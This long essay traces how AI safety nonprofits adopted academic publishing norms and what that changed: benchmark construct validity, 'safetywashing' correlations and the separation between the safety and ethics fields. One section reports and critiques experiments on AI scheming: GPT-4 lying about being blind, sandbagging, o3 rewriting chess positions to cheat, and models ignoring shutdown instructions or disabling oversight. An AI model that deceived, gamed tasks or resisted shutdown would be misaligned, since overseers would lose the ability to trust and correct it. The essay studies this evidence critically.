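The best evidence for imitation predates the new nonprofits by ten years. In March 2011, before he held any position at the Singularity Institute (SIAI), Luke Muehlhauser wrote *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*. He had read about 80% of the literature on machine ethics and thought it had not caught up with Eliezer Yudkowsky's ideas from 2001. One possible reason was that the institute, after ten years, had published nothing in an established peer-reviewed journal.

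Muehlhauser thought that journal articles would make the institute more credible to donors and its views look "less cult-like". He also thought they would answer common questions in a form that outsiders could follow without reading dozens of blog posts. Other clever people might then help with the problem, and some of their criticism would be useful. The first two reasons are about appearances and the others are about the work itself, so even this early argument was only partly about imitating academic prestige.

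His main example shows that academic writing can change more than style. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed building an AI that would do what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. To explain the idea, he described someone who picks box A because they think it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Because this person wants the diamond, Yudkowsky said their "volition" was to take box B.

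Muehlhauser pointed out that philosophers had already written a lot about Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolated volition, under names such as "informed desire". He also thought that Yudkowsky had merged two different cases. Someone who picks the wrong box when looking for a diamond still wants the diamond and is only wrong about how to get it, but someone who grows up differently, or becomes the person they wished to be, may end up wanting something else altogether. A journal reviewer would have asked Yudkowsky to separate these cases, which would have improved the argument regardless of its effect on the institute's reputation.

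Muehlhauser changed his mind within weeks. In April he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, talked to people there and posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (2011). He argued that website articles seemed to have had more readers and influence than journal articles, which took a lot of time, money and expertise. Unusual ideas were also unwelcome in journals, and it was easier to work with established academics. One reader suggested dividing the work so that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford wrote for journals and the Singularity Institute didn't. Another objected that peer review improves papers because authors have to respond to a detailed list of criticisms.

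By December Muehlhauser had become the institute's executive director. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011), he said that people who want tenure have to publish in journals, but people who want to solve hard problems quickly may be wasting their time by doing so. He said that most of the work often came after a journal had accepted an article, and that publication took between four months and two years. He didn't care whether new researchers had a doctorate. But he estimated that the institute had 30 to 40 papers "just waiting to be written", with the thinking already done, and he asked people who could write them to get in touch.

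His position shifted again in 2012. In June he disowned both of his 2011 posts and gave a new list of reasons for writing papers:

- Papers attract busy, clever people who use peer review to decide what to read.
- They save the institute from explaining its ideas separately to each interested person.
- They bring prestige and credibility with people whose opinion matters to the institute.
- They show that the institute can do serious research.
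- They force their authors to write more clearly and connect their ideas to earlier studies.

He later noticed that he hadn't thought to list original research. Almost all the institute's research happened in conversations, on mailing lists and on forums, and papers mostly explained it afterwards. If a journal wanted 30 hours of revisions that he didn't think improved the paper, the institute would submit it elsewhere.

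A critic in the same discussion doubted that the papers would achieve much, because academic prestige comes mostly from elite universities and few of the institute's staff belonged to one. The critic also expected that many academics who say they ignore unreviewed work would find another reason to ignore it once it had passed review. Muehlhauser answered that he only cared about reaching certain people, who would respond to clear writing and proper references. He knew of some who had become interested in the subject through papers by Yudkowsky or by Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who led the Future of Humanity Institute.

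This is close to what DiMaggio and Powell meant by mimicry. The institute didn't know what would persuade outsiders, its director reversed himself twice in 15 months, and it had an admired example in Oxford. Professionalization doesn't explain it well, since Muehlhauser had left a job in IT and was passing on advice from published academics. But it wasn't pure mimicry, because he had specific reasons, some of them good.

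The institute also produced more papers, though not many. In April 2012 it announced on its blog that its researchers had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming that year than in all past years combined (MIRI, 2012). The numbers were eight and five. At least two of the eight were chapters in *The Singularity Hypothesis*, an edited book on the institute's subject. Muehlhauser, who co-wrote both, got some useful comments from reviewers and ignored the rest. Such a book is easier to get into than a general journal, but its reviewers are more likely to understand the argument.

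### Academic form without academic review

Some changes affected only how the work looked. In *New SI publications design*, the institute admitted that its publications were badly and inconsistently formatted. Daniel Dewey, a research associate who later reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy, had made a LaTeX template, and the institute asked volunteers to move the old publications into it. According to a MIRI progress report, remote collaborators were working hard on the conversions.

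Reformatting the old texts didn't require anyone to review them again or add to them, so this is a clear case of adopting the form alone. It may still have been useful, since consistent formatting makes a document easier to read and cite, and one volunteer wanted to do it partly as an excuse to reread the papers. The choice of format also shows which readers the institute had in mind. When a forum reader complained that PDFs were almost as off-putting as a paywall and asked for ordinary web pages, Muehlhauser replied that many people preferred PDFs. He had looked into web versions but thought they weren't worth the cost given the institute's funding at the time.

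Newer organizations have borrowed academic measures of success. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* advertised that 446 fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations, and that MATS had an h-index of 37. This means 37 of the papers had at least 37 citations each. Universities mostly use the h-index to compare individual academics, and an applicant can learn little from it about whether the research made AI safer. But it is quite relevant to the many applicants who want careers in research.

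MATS also makes unreviewed work look like an academic publication. Its research page lists a forecasting model by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2025) with authors, an abstract and a space for citations. The model is a website that estimates when AI might reach superhuman abilities. The forecasters acknowledge that this takes a lot of intuition and guesswork, so the listing doesn't mislead anyone who reads the abstract, but a visitor who only skims the page could easily mistake it for a paper like the others.

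These examples are evidence that organizations want to look academic, but they don't show that imitation made anyone start writing papers. A group full of trained researchers would also count its citations, because its staff have learned to care about them.

### Evidence that would separate the two

Scholars may be too quick to explain similarities between organizations as mimicry. *The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge* (Mizruchi and Fein, 1999) examined how researchers had used DiMaggio and Powell's article and found that they used mimicry as an explanation more often than coercive pressure or professionalization. The same could easily happen with AI safety nonprofits, because it is easier to see that their papers resemble a university's than to find out who wanted those papers.

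The best test would be to look at work that outsiders never see. If trained researchers brought the norms with them, they should compare their method with strong alternatives even in an internal memo, because they wouldn't trust the result otherwise. An organization that only wants to look academic has no reason to make that comparison. Nanda's advice suggests a practical version of this test. If a group posts one version of a paper on arXiv and submits another to a conference, the differences show what its researchers did only to satisfy reviewers.

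Tracking staff moves would also help distinguish the two explanations, since only professionalization predicts that an organization will start publishing papers when the people who write them join and stop when they leave. Author lists and employment histories are mostly public, so someone could check this for a dozen organizations without internal documents.

The order of events helps answer the question in the clearest cases. The Singularity Institute decided it wanted papers, then had to look for people who could write them. FAR.AI had a leader with a research doctorate from the start, and its first publications were on ordinary machine learning topics that would have done little to advertise a group worried about dangerous AI.

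## What did publishing as machine learning papers change in the research?

Writing papers made some safety research clearer and tied it more closely to earlier work. It did less for the quality of the evidence, because conferences accept many benchmarks that may not measure what their names suggest. It is harder to tell whether papers also changed which problems researchers chose, since AI models became good enough to experiment on in the same years.

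### Writing for strangers

Academic articles written to impress reviewers had frustrated one machine learning researcher who replied to David Krueger's 2023 post when they were a graduate student, but they often found research on LessWrong harder to understand. Machine learning colleagues who didn't know the safety literature had told them the same. Another reader thought safety researchers should adopt the habit of comparing results with earlier work because it helps their research build on itself, though machine learning researchers are often bad at it themselves.

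Releasing code and data is another habit that spread. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) sharply criticized experiments on AI scheming but credited the field with high standards for releasing data and code, which lets other researchers repeat a test. As far as they could tell, none of the studies they had cited as evidence of scheming had yet passed formal peer review. The researchers behind these studies had therefore adopted a good machine learning custom without a conference requiring it.

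### What papers cost and what they save

Steven Byrnes and David Manheim had the most detailed argument about this under Krueger's post. Byrnes, an alignment researcher with a physics background who focuses on brain algorithms, thought that aiming for conferences would halve some researchers' useful output. Manheim supported Krueger and called publication a public good.

Byrnes used letters for different kinds of work:

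- A is actual progress.
- B is legible signs of progress.
- C is figuring things out.
- D is communicating those things to people worried about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe.
- E is communicating them to the machine learning community.

In an earlier comment he had used A and B for technical and accessible writing, so the thread is easy to misread.

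Byrnes thought everyone has an incentive to neglect A for B, because B brings grants, jobs and status. A paper can be a good example of B and contain hardly any A. He pointed out that academics themselves complain about colleagues who chase fashionable topics or split one result into several papers.

He strongly supported doing some E, but suspected that safety researchers already did slightly too much of it. People employed by computer science departments, such as Krueger, do it constantly and will keep doing it. Good ideas can reach machine learning through them, or through outsiders who gradually learn the jargon. He thought conferences would halve some researchers' useful output, by which he meant C and D. He compared safety researchers to climate modelers, who should spend most of their time improving their models with other climate modelers, in their own jargon.

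David Manheim, in *All of Davidmanheim's Comments + Replies*, agreed that people do too much B, but thought they did too little D or did it badly. He argued that clearer forum posts would take much less extra work to turn into papers. He also warned that researchers can easily convince themselves they are making progress when reviewers would quickly dismiss the work as "duplicative of work you're unaware of" or incompletely thought out. He thought many of them weren't really weighing the drawbacks of papers against the benefits, because they had never written a reviewed paper and didn't have the skills.

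Byrnes offered his own work as a counterexample. He writes some posts for neuroscientists, and he emails researchers whose work he discusses to ask for comments before publishing. He was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the same time on peer-reviewed papers. Sometimes an author told him that he might be the first person, apart from close collaborators and referees, to read their paper in detail. Manheim replied that Byrnes was unusually proactive and had a doctorate, and that early-career researchers without one find it hard to be taken seriously unless they have a record that is easier for others to assess.

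People who favor papers and people who favor posts disagree mainly about how much unreviewed work is wasted. Suppose a researcher can produce either ten posts or five papers a year, and every paper is new and correct. If two of the ten posts repeat something already known or contain a serious mistake, eight are useful, so each paper must be 1.6 times as useful as a good post to match them. If five of the posts are bad, a paper only has to be as useful as a good post. Nobody has measured how many posts are duplicates, and the share probably varies a lot between subjects.

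There are some examples, such as Redwood's injury project and Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. One outside reader of Krueger's post complained about forum discussions of "semiotic physics", which applied the mathematics of complex systems to language models as though nobody had tried this before. But authors can search the literature without submitting to a conference.

Byrnes and Manheim agreed much more about preprints. Manheim endorsed starting with them, although they bring less feedback than peer review. Byrnes thought posting a paper on arXiv was sometimes a great choice. Someone who accepts both views would write more preprints, even at 90 to 150 hours each, and submit only some of them to conferences.

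Conference review also happens only once. Machine learning conferences have no official way to correct a flawed paper after accepting it, according to a 2025 paper, also titled *Position*, that proposes a track for refutations and critiques. On a forum, a reader can point out the mistake below the post, where later readers will see it.

In a later review of Krueger's post, Manheim wrote that there had been "significant movement in this direction in the past 2 years". He wanted this change and gave no figures.

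### What a benchmark score can tell you

Machine learning reviewers usually expect experiments, and often a benchmark score. The score is only useful if the benchmark measures what it is named for, a property called construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from psychological testing, where nobody can directly check whether a personality test is right, and defines it as how strongly a benchmark's score supports claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

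Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with short answers. A program marks an answer correct if it matches the expected one. GSM8K was meant to probe informal reasoning, but a model also has to understand the text and do the arithmetic. Models did noticeably worse on a new set of similar questions, which suggests that some had seen the old ones, or something very like them, in training. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but it is weaker evidence about logical reasoning in general.

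Calibration is a clearer example, because the problem shows up in the formula. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often assess this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence c and is right a fraction a of the time, a simplified version of the score is:

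(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The first term measures calibration. The second depends only on the model's accuracy, and when accuracy is above 50%, it gets smaller as accuracy rises. The table compares two invented models.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 95% |
| Stated confidence | 60% | 85% |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy term | 0.24 | 0.0475 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.0575 |

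Model 1 is perfectly calibrated, while Model 2's confidence differs from its accuracy by ten percentage points. Model 2 still gets a much better Brier score because it answers more questions correctly. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its lower Brier score as progress on calibration, even if calibration hadn't improved.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that uses only the calibration term. They thought the Brier score might be fine for comparing two techniques on the same model, where accuracy may stay about the same, but highly misleading for comparing different models.

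### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren and colleagues studied how many safety benchmarks had this problem. They used the word "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary capability improvements as safety improvements. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the study, using machine learning methods to criticize benchmarks in its own field.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, including GSM8K and several sets of exam-style questions. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This gave each model a single capabilities score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models.

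They then ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety benchmark, adjusting the scores so that higher always meant safer. The Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, about zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cited a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics parts of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests. Their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. They called correlations below 40% low.

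| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Used to test human oversight of AI on long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
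| GCG attacks | Resisting attack text found by an algorithm | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI, power | Not seeking power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to models' general capability. A high score on TruthfulQA, which researchers often used in work on truthfulness and deception, mostly showed that a model was generally capable. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and knew more that could help someone build a weapon, so making models more capable would not automatically improve results on those benchmarks.

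This method can't distinguish between two explanations for a high correlation. TruthfulQA may be measuring general knowledge rather than truthfulness, or more capable models may really be less likely to repeat misconceptions, in which case the benchmark is valid. Ren and colleagues thought that in the second case safety researchers should probably work on something else, because the problem will shrink as models improve. That is a sensible argument about priorities, but it doesn't show that the benchmark fails to measure truthfulness. They also pointed out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

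The figures describe models from 2024 and earlier and may not hold for current ones. The method is more useful than the figures because anyone who releases a safety benchmark can calculate the same correlation. Ren and colleagues recommended that everyone do so.

They doubted that a benchmark's instructions would prevent its misuse. For example, BBQ, a test of social bias, has one part with ambiguous questions and another in which the text makes the answer clear. The BBQ paper presented the second part as a comparison for the first, but Google DeepMind reported scores on the second part as a safety result, even though they had a 76.8% correlation with capabilities.

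Ren and colleagues described three ways safetywashing arises. People may assume that any paper by a well-known safety team is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers may describe capability work as safety work in grant applications. The last of these would be a direct harm of rewarding papers, but the correlations don't show how often it happens.

Ren and colleagues also concluded that alignment theory, the tradition of arguing step by step from future dangers to present research problems, was counterproductive as a guide to machine learning research, though they accepted that speculation can help identify possible failures. This conclusion goes further than their evidence. They showed that verbal arguments are a poor way to predict which existing benchmarks track capability. But many arguments about alignment concern systems for which no benchmark exists, and they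 left out several areas of safety, such as transparency, because those areas had no well-established benchmarks.

### What reviewers let through

Safety benchmarks are not unusually bad. Bean and colleagues examined language model benchmarks from six leading conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They started with 46,114 papers from 2018 to 2024 and found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. A language model and then 29 expert reviewers narrowed these down to 445, all of which had passed peer review.

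Almost all the benchmarks had a weakness. About 78% defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% included any evidence of validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 36 of the benchmarks concerned alignment, and these were often meant to measure things people disagree about, such as harmlessness.

Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 84. If their errors are independent, the uncertainty in the difference (one standard error) is about five points, so the four-point lead could easily be luck. A paper that skips this calculation might still report the second model as the new best.

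Many benchmarks also used questions that happened to be available. Bean and colleagues gave the example of a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well the model would handle larger ones.

A nonprofit that gets a benchmark into one of these conferences hasn't shown that the benchmark is valid. But the study didn't compare reviewed benchmarks with unreviewed ones, so its results don't show that peer review is useless. Benchmarks released without review may be worse. The reviewers' judgments also varied. When two of them read the same paper, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

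Some researchers have started testing whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two tests from psychology to 56 benchmarks. Convergent validity means a score agrees with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity means it does not simply follow measures of something else. TruthfulQA scores are closely linked to general capability, which is a reason to doubt the benchmark's discriminant validity.

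### Chimpanzees and scheming models

Some of the best-known safety experiments instead had too little scientific discipline. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

Researchers in those years believed that chimpanzees and gorillas were learning to make sentences in sign language. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to show this with a chimpanzee called Nim. When he analysed the recordings, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs of begging for an orange. Funding for the field disappeared after Terrace published his results.

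Summerfield and colleagues thought that studies of scheming were repeating some of these mistakes. They criticized researchers for relying on anecdotes, often having no hypothesis or control condition, not saying clearly what would count as scheming, and describing models as though they had human intentions.

In a famous story, GPT-4 reportedly tried to hire someone on the website TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Without the full transcript, outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie.

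In a study of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. In the control condition, they told it to answer correctly. The comparison shows that the model can follow either instruction, which is much less alarming than a model that hides its abilities on its own initiative.

Another study examined whether models cheat at chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, compared with 8% for DeepSeek R1, and Summerfield and colleagues accepted o3's attempts as evidence of cheating. But the study's researchers also counted unexpected moves as hacks because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when it may simply be playing badly.

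Summerfield and colleagues suggested replacing the frightening scenarios in these experiments with mundane ones. A model told to finish a task at all costs and then to shut itself down sometimes keeps going. Researchers could also tell it to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better, a test few people would see as evidence of a threat to humanity. If the model wavers in the same way, the shutdown result may only show that models handle contradictory instructions inconsistently.

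The critics didn't claim that scheming was impossible or even unlikely in future models, and they said that not every criticism applied to every study. They also noted that more researchers were using control conditions and statistics, and that some had registered parts of their analysis in advance.

Apollo Research provides some evidence that writing a paper raises the standard of research. In a blog post on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 could tell it was being tested, Apollo warned that the analysis was less rigorous than its "standard for a published paper". Apollo evidently chose not to apply that higher standard to a quick note. People cited the note widely despite the warning.

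Publishing a paper doesn't guarantee better controls, though. Summerfield and colleagues also criticized full preprints, including one in which researchers told a model to pursue its goal "at all costs" and then gave it a reason to disable its oversight. Conference reviewers might have asked for a better control condition, but the 445 reviewed benchmarks suggest they often wouldn't have. Control conditions and construct validity come mainly from experimental psychology, so a safety nonprofit could follow every machine learning publication norm and still neglect them.

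### Easier papers and harder problems

Byrnes worried most that conferences would change what people worked on, and they do create an incentive to change. In *Throwback Thursday*, Raffel described the best strategy for a researcher who only wants to get as many papers accepted as possible. Because outstanding papers are rare and take a long time, that researcher should write many middling papers and resubmit each one until a set of reviewers accepts it. A safety researcher who followed this strategy would avoid a question that might take three years and produce nothing.

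Benchmarks may have a similar effect. Once a problem has a score, other researchers can compete to improve it, and funders can see who is ahead. Ren and colleagues thought popular benchmarks influence where effort and money go. That influence helps if the score measures something important. If it mostly measures capability, safety researchers may spend years on a problem that larger models would have solved anyway. At least one alignment journal refuses benchmark papers.

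People who changed their research because of a conference are much harder to find. Byrnes had nothing that would fit a machine learning conference and kept working on the brain. Neel Nanda tells the people he mentors to wait until near the end to package their work for reviewers. Both knew about the incentive and resisted it, but people who changed their research because of it are unlikely to say so in forum comments.

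Kirchner and colleagues found in 2022 that theoretical work appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. This doesn't show whether publishing changed what researchers worked on. They may have chosen applied problems because they wanted to publish, or published because they already had applied results. Only a study that followed the same people over several years could show which came first.

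### What better models explain

Better language models explain the growth in experiments more convincingly than publication norms do. Machine learning conferences expected experiments long before 2018, yet only 14 of the 2,189 papers that matched Bean and colleagues' search came from 2018 and 2019. Most came from the last few years of the search period. Part of the increase is an artifact, because the search covered fewer conferences in 2018 and 2019, and researchers may have used other words for similar work. But the main change was that language models had become worth testing, and researchers throughout machine learning responded.

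The scheming studies also suggest that researchers didn't need conference deadlines to make them run experiments. Summerfield and colleagues found that researchers had published much of this work in blog posts or social media threads. Redwood also ran experiments for years and put many of the results only on the Alignment Forum. The scheming studies did require a model that could, for instance, find the file containing a chess position and try to change it.

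Authors added related-work sections and checked results more thoroughly before submitting them, and better models can't explain either change. More capable models played no part in the extra checks in the conference version of Nanda's grokking analysis, because the network was tiny and both versions studied the same behavior. Publication probably prompted those checks, although the new co-authors also contributed a lot.

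Benchmarks needed both capable models and the custom of comparing systems on shared tasks. Without capable models, there would have been little to measure, and the custom made a score the obvious way to report the result. A nonprofit worried about deceptive models could have published detailed case studies instead, much as a doctor describes an unusual patient. Of the conference benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81% relied at least partly on exact matching, which works only if a question has a fixed answer. This favors such questions over those that require someone to judge a model's behavior, and better models don't explain that preference.

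It is still unclear how much publication norms and better models each changed which problems researchers chose. arXiv's recent rule against unreviewed position papers may help to separate the two effects, because it made such papers harder to publish while models kept improving. If publication norms strongly influence what people study, researchers who depend on arXiv should now write fewer conceptual papers, while those who mainly post on forums should write about as many as before. If better models are the main cause, conceptual work should decline in both groups or in neither.

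## Who came to treat the work as legitimate?

Governments now draw on papers and reports by AI safety nonprofits, and machine learning researchers take the subject more seriously than they did ten years ago. Many ethics researchers and social scientists remain unconvinced. These audiences may be judging different things, though. A paper offers evidence for its result, but a reader can accept that result, such as METR's estimate of the length of tasks an AI agent can complete, without trusting METR as an organization. A reader who trusts METR's measurements may still doubt that AI will ever cause a catastrophe.

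### Machine learning researchers

Academics used to distrust people who worried about existential risk from AI. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared this to the suspicion people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. She told Transformer that safety had since become a "super, super hot topic". Transformer was quite critical of safety nonprofits, even though it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, which also funds many of them.

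Academics may take up a safety topic for reasons that have little to do with published papers. In 2024, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked that people work on mechanistic interpretability because students need advisers, funders need someone to fund, and there is free pizza. Some language-processing researchers also complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods. These critics don't fully accept the people working on interpretability, though they don't reject the topic itself.

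In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers, who mostly study present harms such as biased decisions. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the two main ethics conferences. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these papers, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both.

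Among the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. With two groups of similar size, random pairing would keep only about half within a group.

They also shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors at random to see which patterns would appear by chance. The table compares the results.

| | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
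|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics pairs of authors connected within five co-authorship steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest paths between the groups that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest paths between the groups that run through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |

The first row is good evidence that the groups are separate, since about a fifth fewer pairs are connected than would be by chance. The other rows are less striking. Roytburg and Miller emphasized that a handful of authors connect the two fields, but a handful would connect the network almost as strongly if the labels were random.

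The divide is also less complete than the 83.1% suggests. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had papers that matched both kinds of terms. Some may have used an ethics term only once in a safety paper, so the share who work in both fields may be smaller.

Both groups published much more during this period. The yearly total of safety and ethics papers rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, according to the conference version of Roytburg and Miller's study. Publishing at the same conferences evidently hasn't been enough to make the two groups work together.

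The subjects of safety and ethics research may be converging anyway. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software to compare the meaning of titles and abstracts, and found that safety papers had become more like the average ethics paper. Both fields now study misleading benchmarks, for example, although ethics researchers care more about fairness and safety researchers about dangerous capabilities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warned that AI writing tools might explain part of the recent trend by making everyone's prose more alike.

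### Citations from outside

Co-authorship is a strict test of acceptance, because researchers can rely on a result without wanting to write a paper with the people who found it. Roytburg and Miller acknowledged that they had measured social separation and might have missed intellectual influence. They also left out arXiv preprints and didn't separate nonprofits from universities and companies, so their figures are weak evidence about nonprofits in particular.

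Citations of nonprofit papers by researchers outside the safety community would be a better test, but nobody seems to have counted them. The totals that organizations such as MATS advertise don't separate these from citations by colleagues.

Roytburg and Miller, of Carnegie Mellon and Emory, cite Redwood's paper on AI control and the Center for AI Safety's *Safetywashing*. They use *Safetywashing* to support the criticism that safety research treats benchmark scores as a substitute for human values. These outside researchers accepted the nonprofit's result and used it to criticize the nonprofit's own field, though a citation count would not show the criticism.

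Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also accepted nonprofits as a source of research. More than three-quarters of the safety papers in their survey came from a list that included Redwood, METR, FAR.AI and MIRI as well as companies and university groups. They left out blog posts because these usually lack the standard metadata their software needed, such as title, authors and abstract, and not because of prestige. An organization that published the same findings only as posts would have been missing from the survey.

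Machine learning researchers can treat safety work as legitimate without accepting the concern about catastrophe. *AI Safety for Everyone* found that peer-reviewed safety research covers such a wide range of risks that associating the field mainly with existential ones is misleading. A reviewer who accepts a safety paper on making image classifiers robust, for example, takes no position on human extinction.

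### Social scientists and critics

Some critics focus more on the research community than on individual results. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) argued that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. These groups had formed around effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future. Shazeda Ahmed did this research with colleagues at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy.

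Ahmed and colleagues described four activities that sustain the AI safety community: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They illustrated how these work with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* and the forums, and decides to work on risks from AI. The student gets a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Later, the student realizes that the community is also influencing journalists and policymakers.

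Money is an important part of Ahmed and colleagues' account. In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund. The fund supported organizations, research and media projects that spread the community's ideas. It closed when his company went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues thought the community remained strong.

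Uploading a paper to arXiv does little to answer the criticism that the same people fund, write, discuss and publicize the research. But knowing why someone believes a claim doesn't settle whether it is true. A researcher with no interest in longtermism could repeat METR's measurements and check the results. The community's values probably have more influence on which questions people ask and how they interpret ambiguous results, such as those of some scheming experiments.

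Conference acceptance may not impress these critics either. Ahmed and colleagues published their article in a special issue of *First Monday* edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the two editors, who thought that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what can be said in mainstream computer science publications. Someone who believes this is unlikely to see NeurIPS as an independent judge.

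Ahmed's criticism later became broader. According to the description of a podcast episode, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she argues that the field sustains itself by reproducing its own sense of urgency, and that much of it rests on American hostility to China. Better experiments wouldn't remove this objection, because she objects to the concern itself and the politics around it.

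The article drew little response on LessWrong, where one might have expected more. A link to it received three short comments. One reader found the introduction hard to follow and couldn't identify the main point, the person who posted the link explained that they weren't an author, and the third comment was about formatting.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives a more substantial reply. It accepts the worry that a close-knit community relying on trust and reputation may end up thinking alike, but objects that Ahmed and colleagues set no minimum standards for research. It proposes some, including mandatory public sharing of research materials and ways for outsiders to verify claims. The objection is a little unfair, since Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe a community, not regulate it. But the proposal is sensible, because how well researchers know each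 other matters less if strangers can check their work.

### Preprints that look like reviewed papers

A preprint can look exactly like a conference paper, so a journalist or official unfamiliar with the customs of machine learning could easily assume that independent scientists have checked it. The preprint then gets the credibility of peer review without having gone through it, even if its authors never claimed that it had.

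This credibility is worth having. Transformer cites a Pew survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists would act in the public's best interests. Transformer argues that safety researchers gave up the "inherited legitimacy of academia" when they built their own system of forums, funders and training programmes. An academic-looking preprint can restore some of that legitimacy among readers who judge by appearance.

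University and company researchers post preprints that look like peer-reviewed papers, so nonprofits aren't the only ones who benefit when readers confuse the two. Peer review would also remove less doubt than outsiders might think, given how often two NeurIPS committees disagreed about the same submissions. But the confusion probably does more harm in AI safety than in most of machine learning, because alarming results attract readers who can't judge the methods.

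*An alignment journal coming soon* announces a planned journal that would pay reviewers and have them write a "reviewer abstract" rather than only accept or reject a paper. The abstract could tell readers that a reviewer thought an experiment was sound but its conclusion too strong, which they can't learn from a conference's name on a paper.

### Governments

The best evidence of what governments accept is a report they commissioned. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. World leaders had asked for such a report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Subject experts checked early drafts. A panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organizations then commented on the whole text, as did senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. The writers kept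 full control over the content.

Bengio and colleagues described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks appears slowly. Acting too early may produce useless or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Writers who take this dilemma seriously can't easily restrict themselves to peer-reviewed work.

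Of the 91 references numbered 15 to 105, which mostly concern how companies build AI systems, 46 are arXiv papers. Some of these also appeared at conferences, so not all 46 went unreviewed. The references also include METR's study of task lengths, an Apollo preprint on AI systems that companies use internally, and a web report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another nonprofit.

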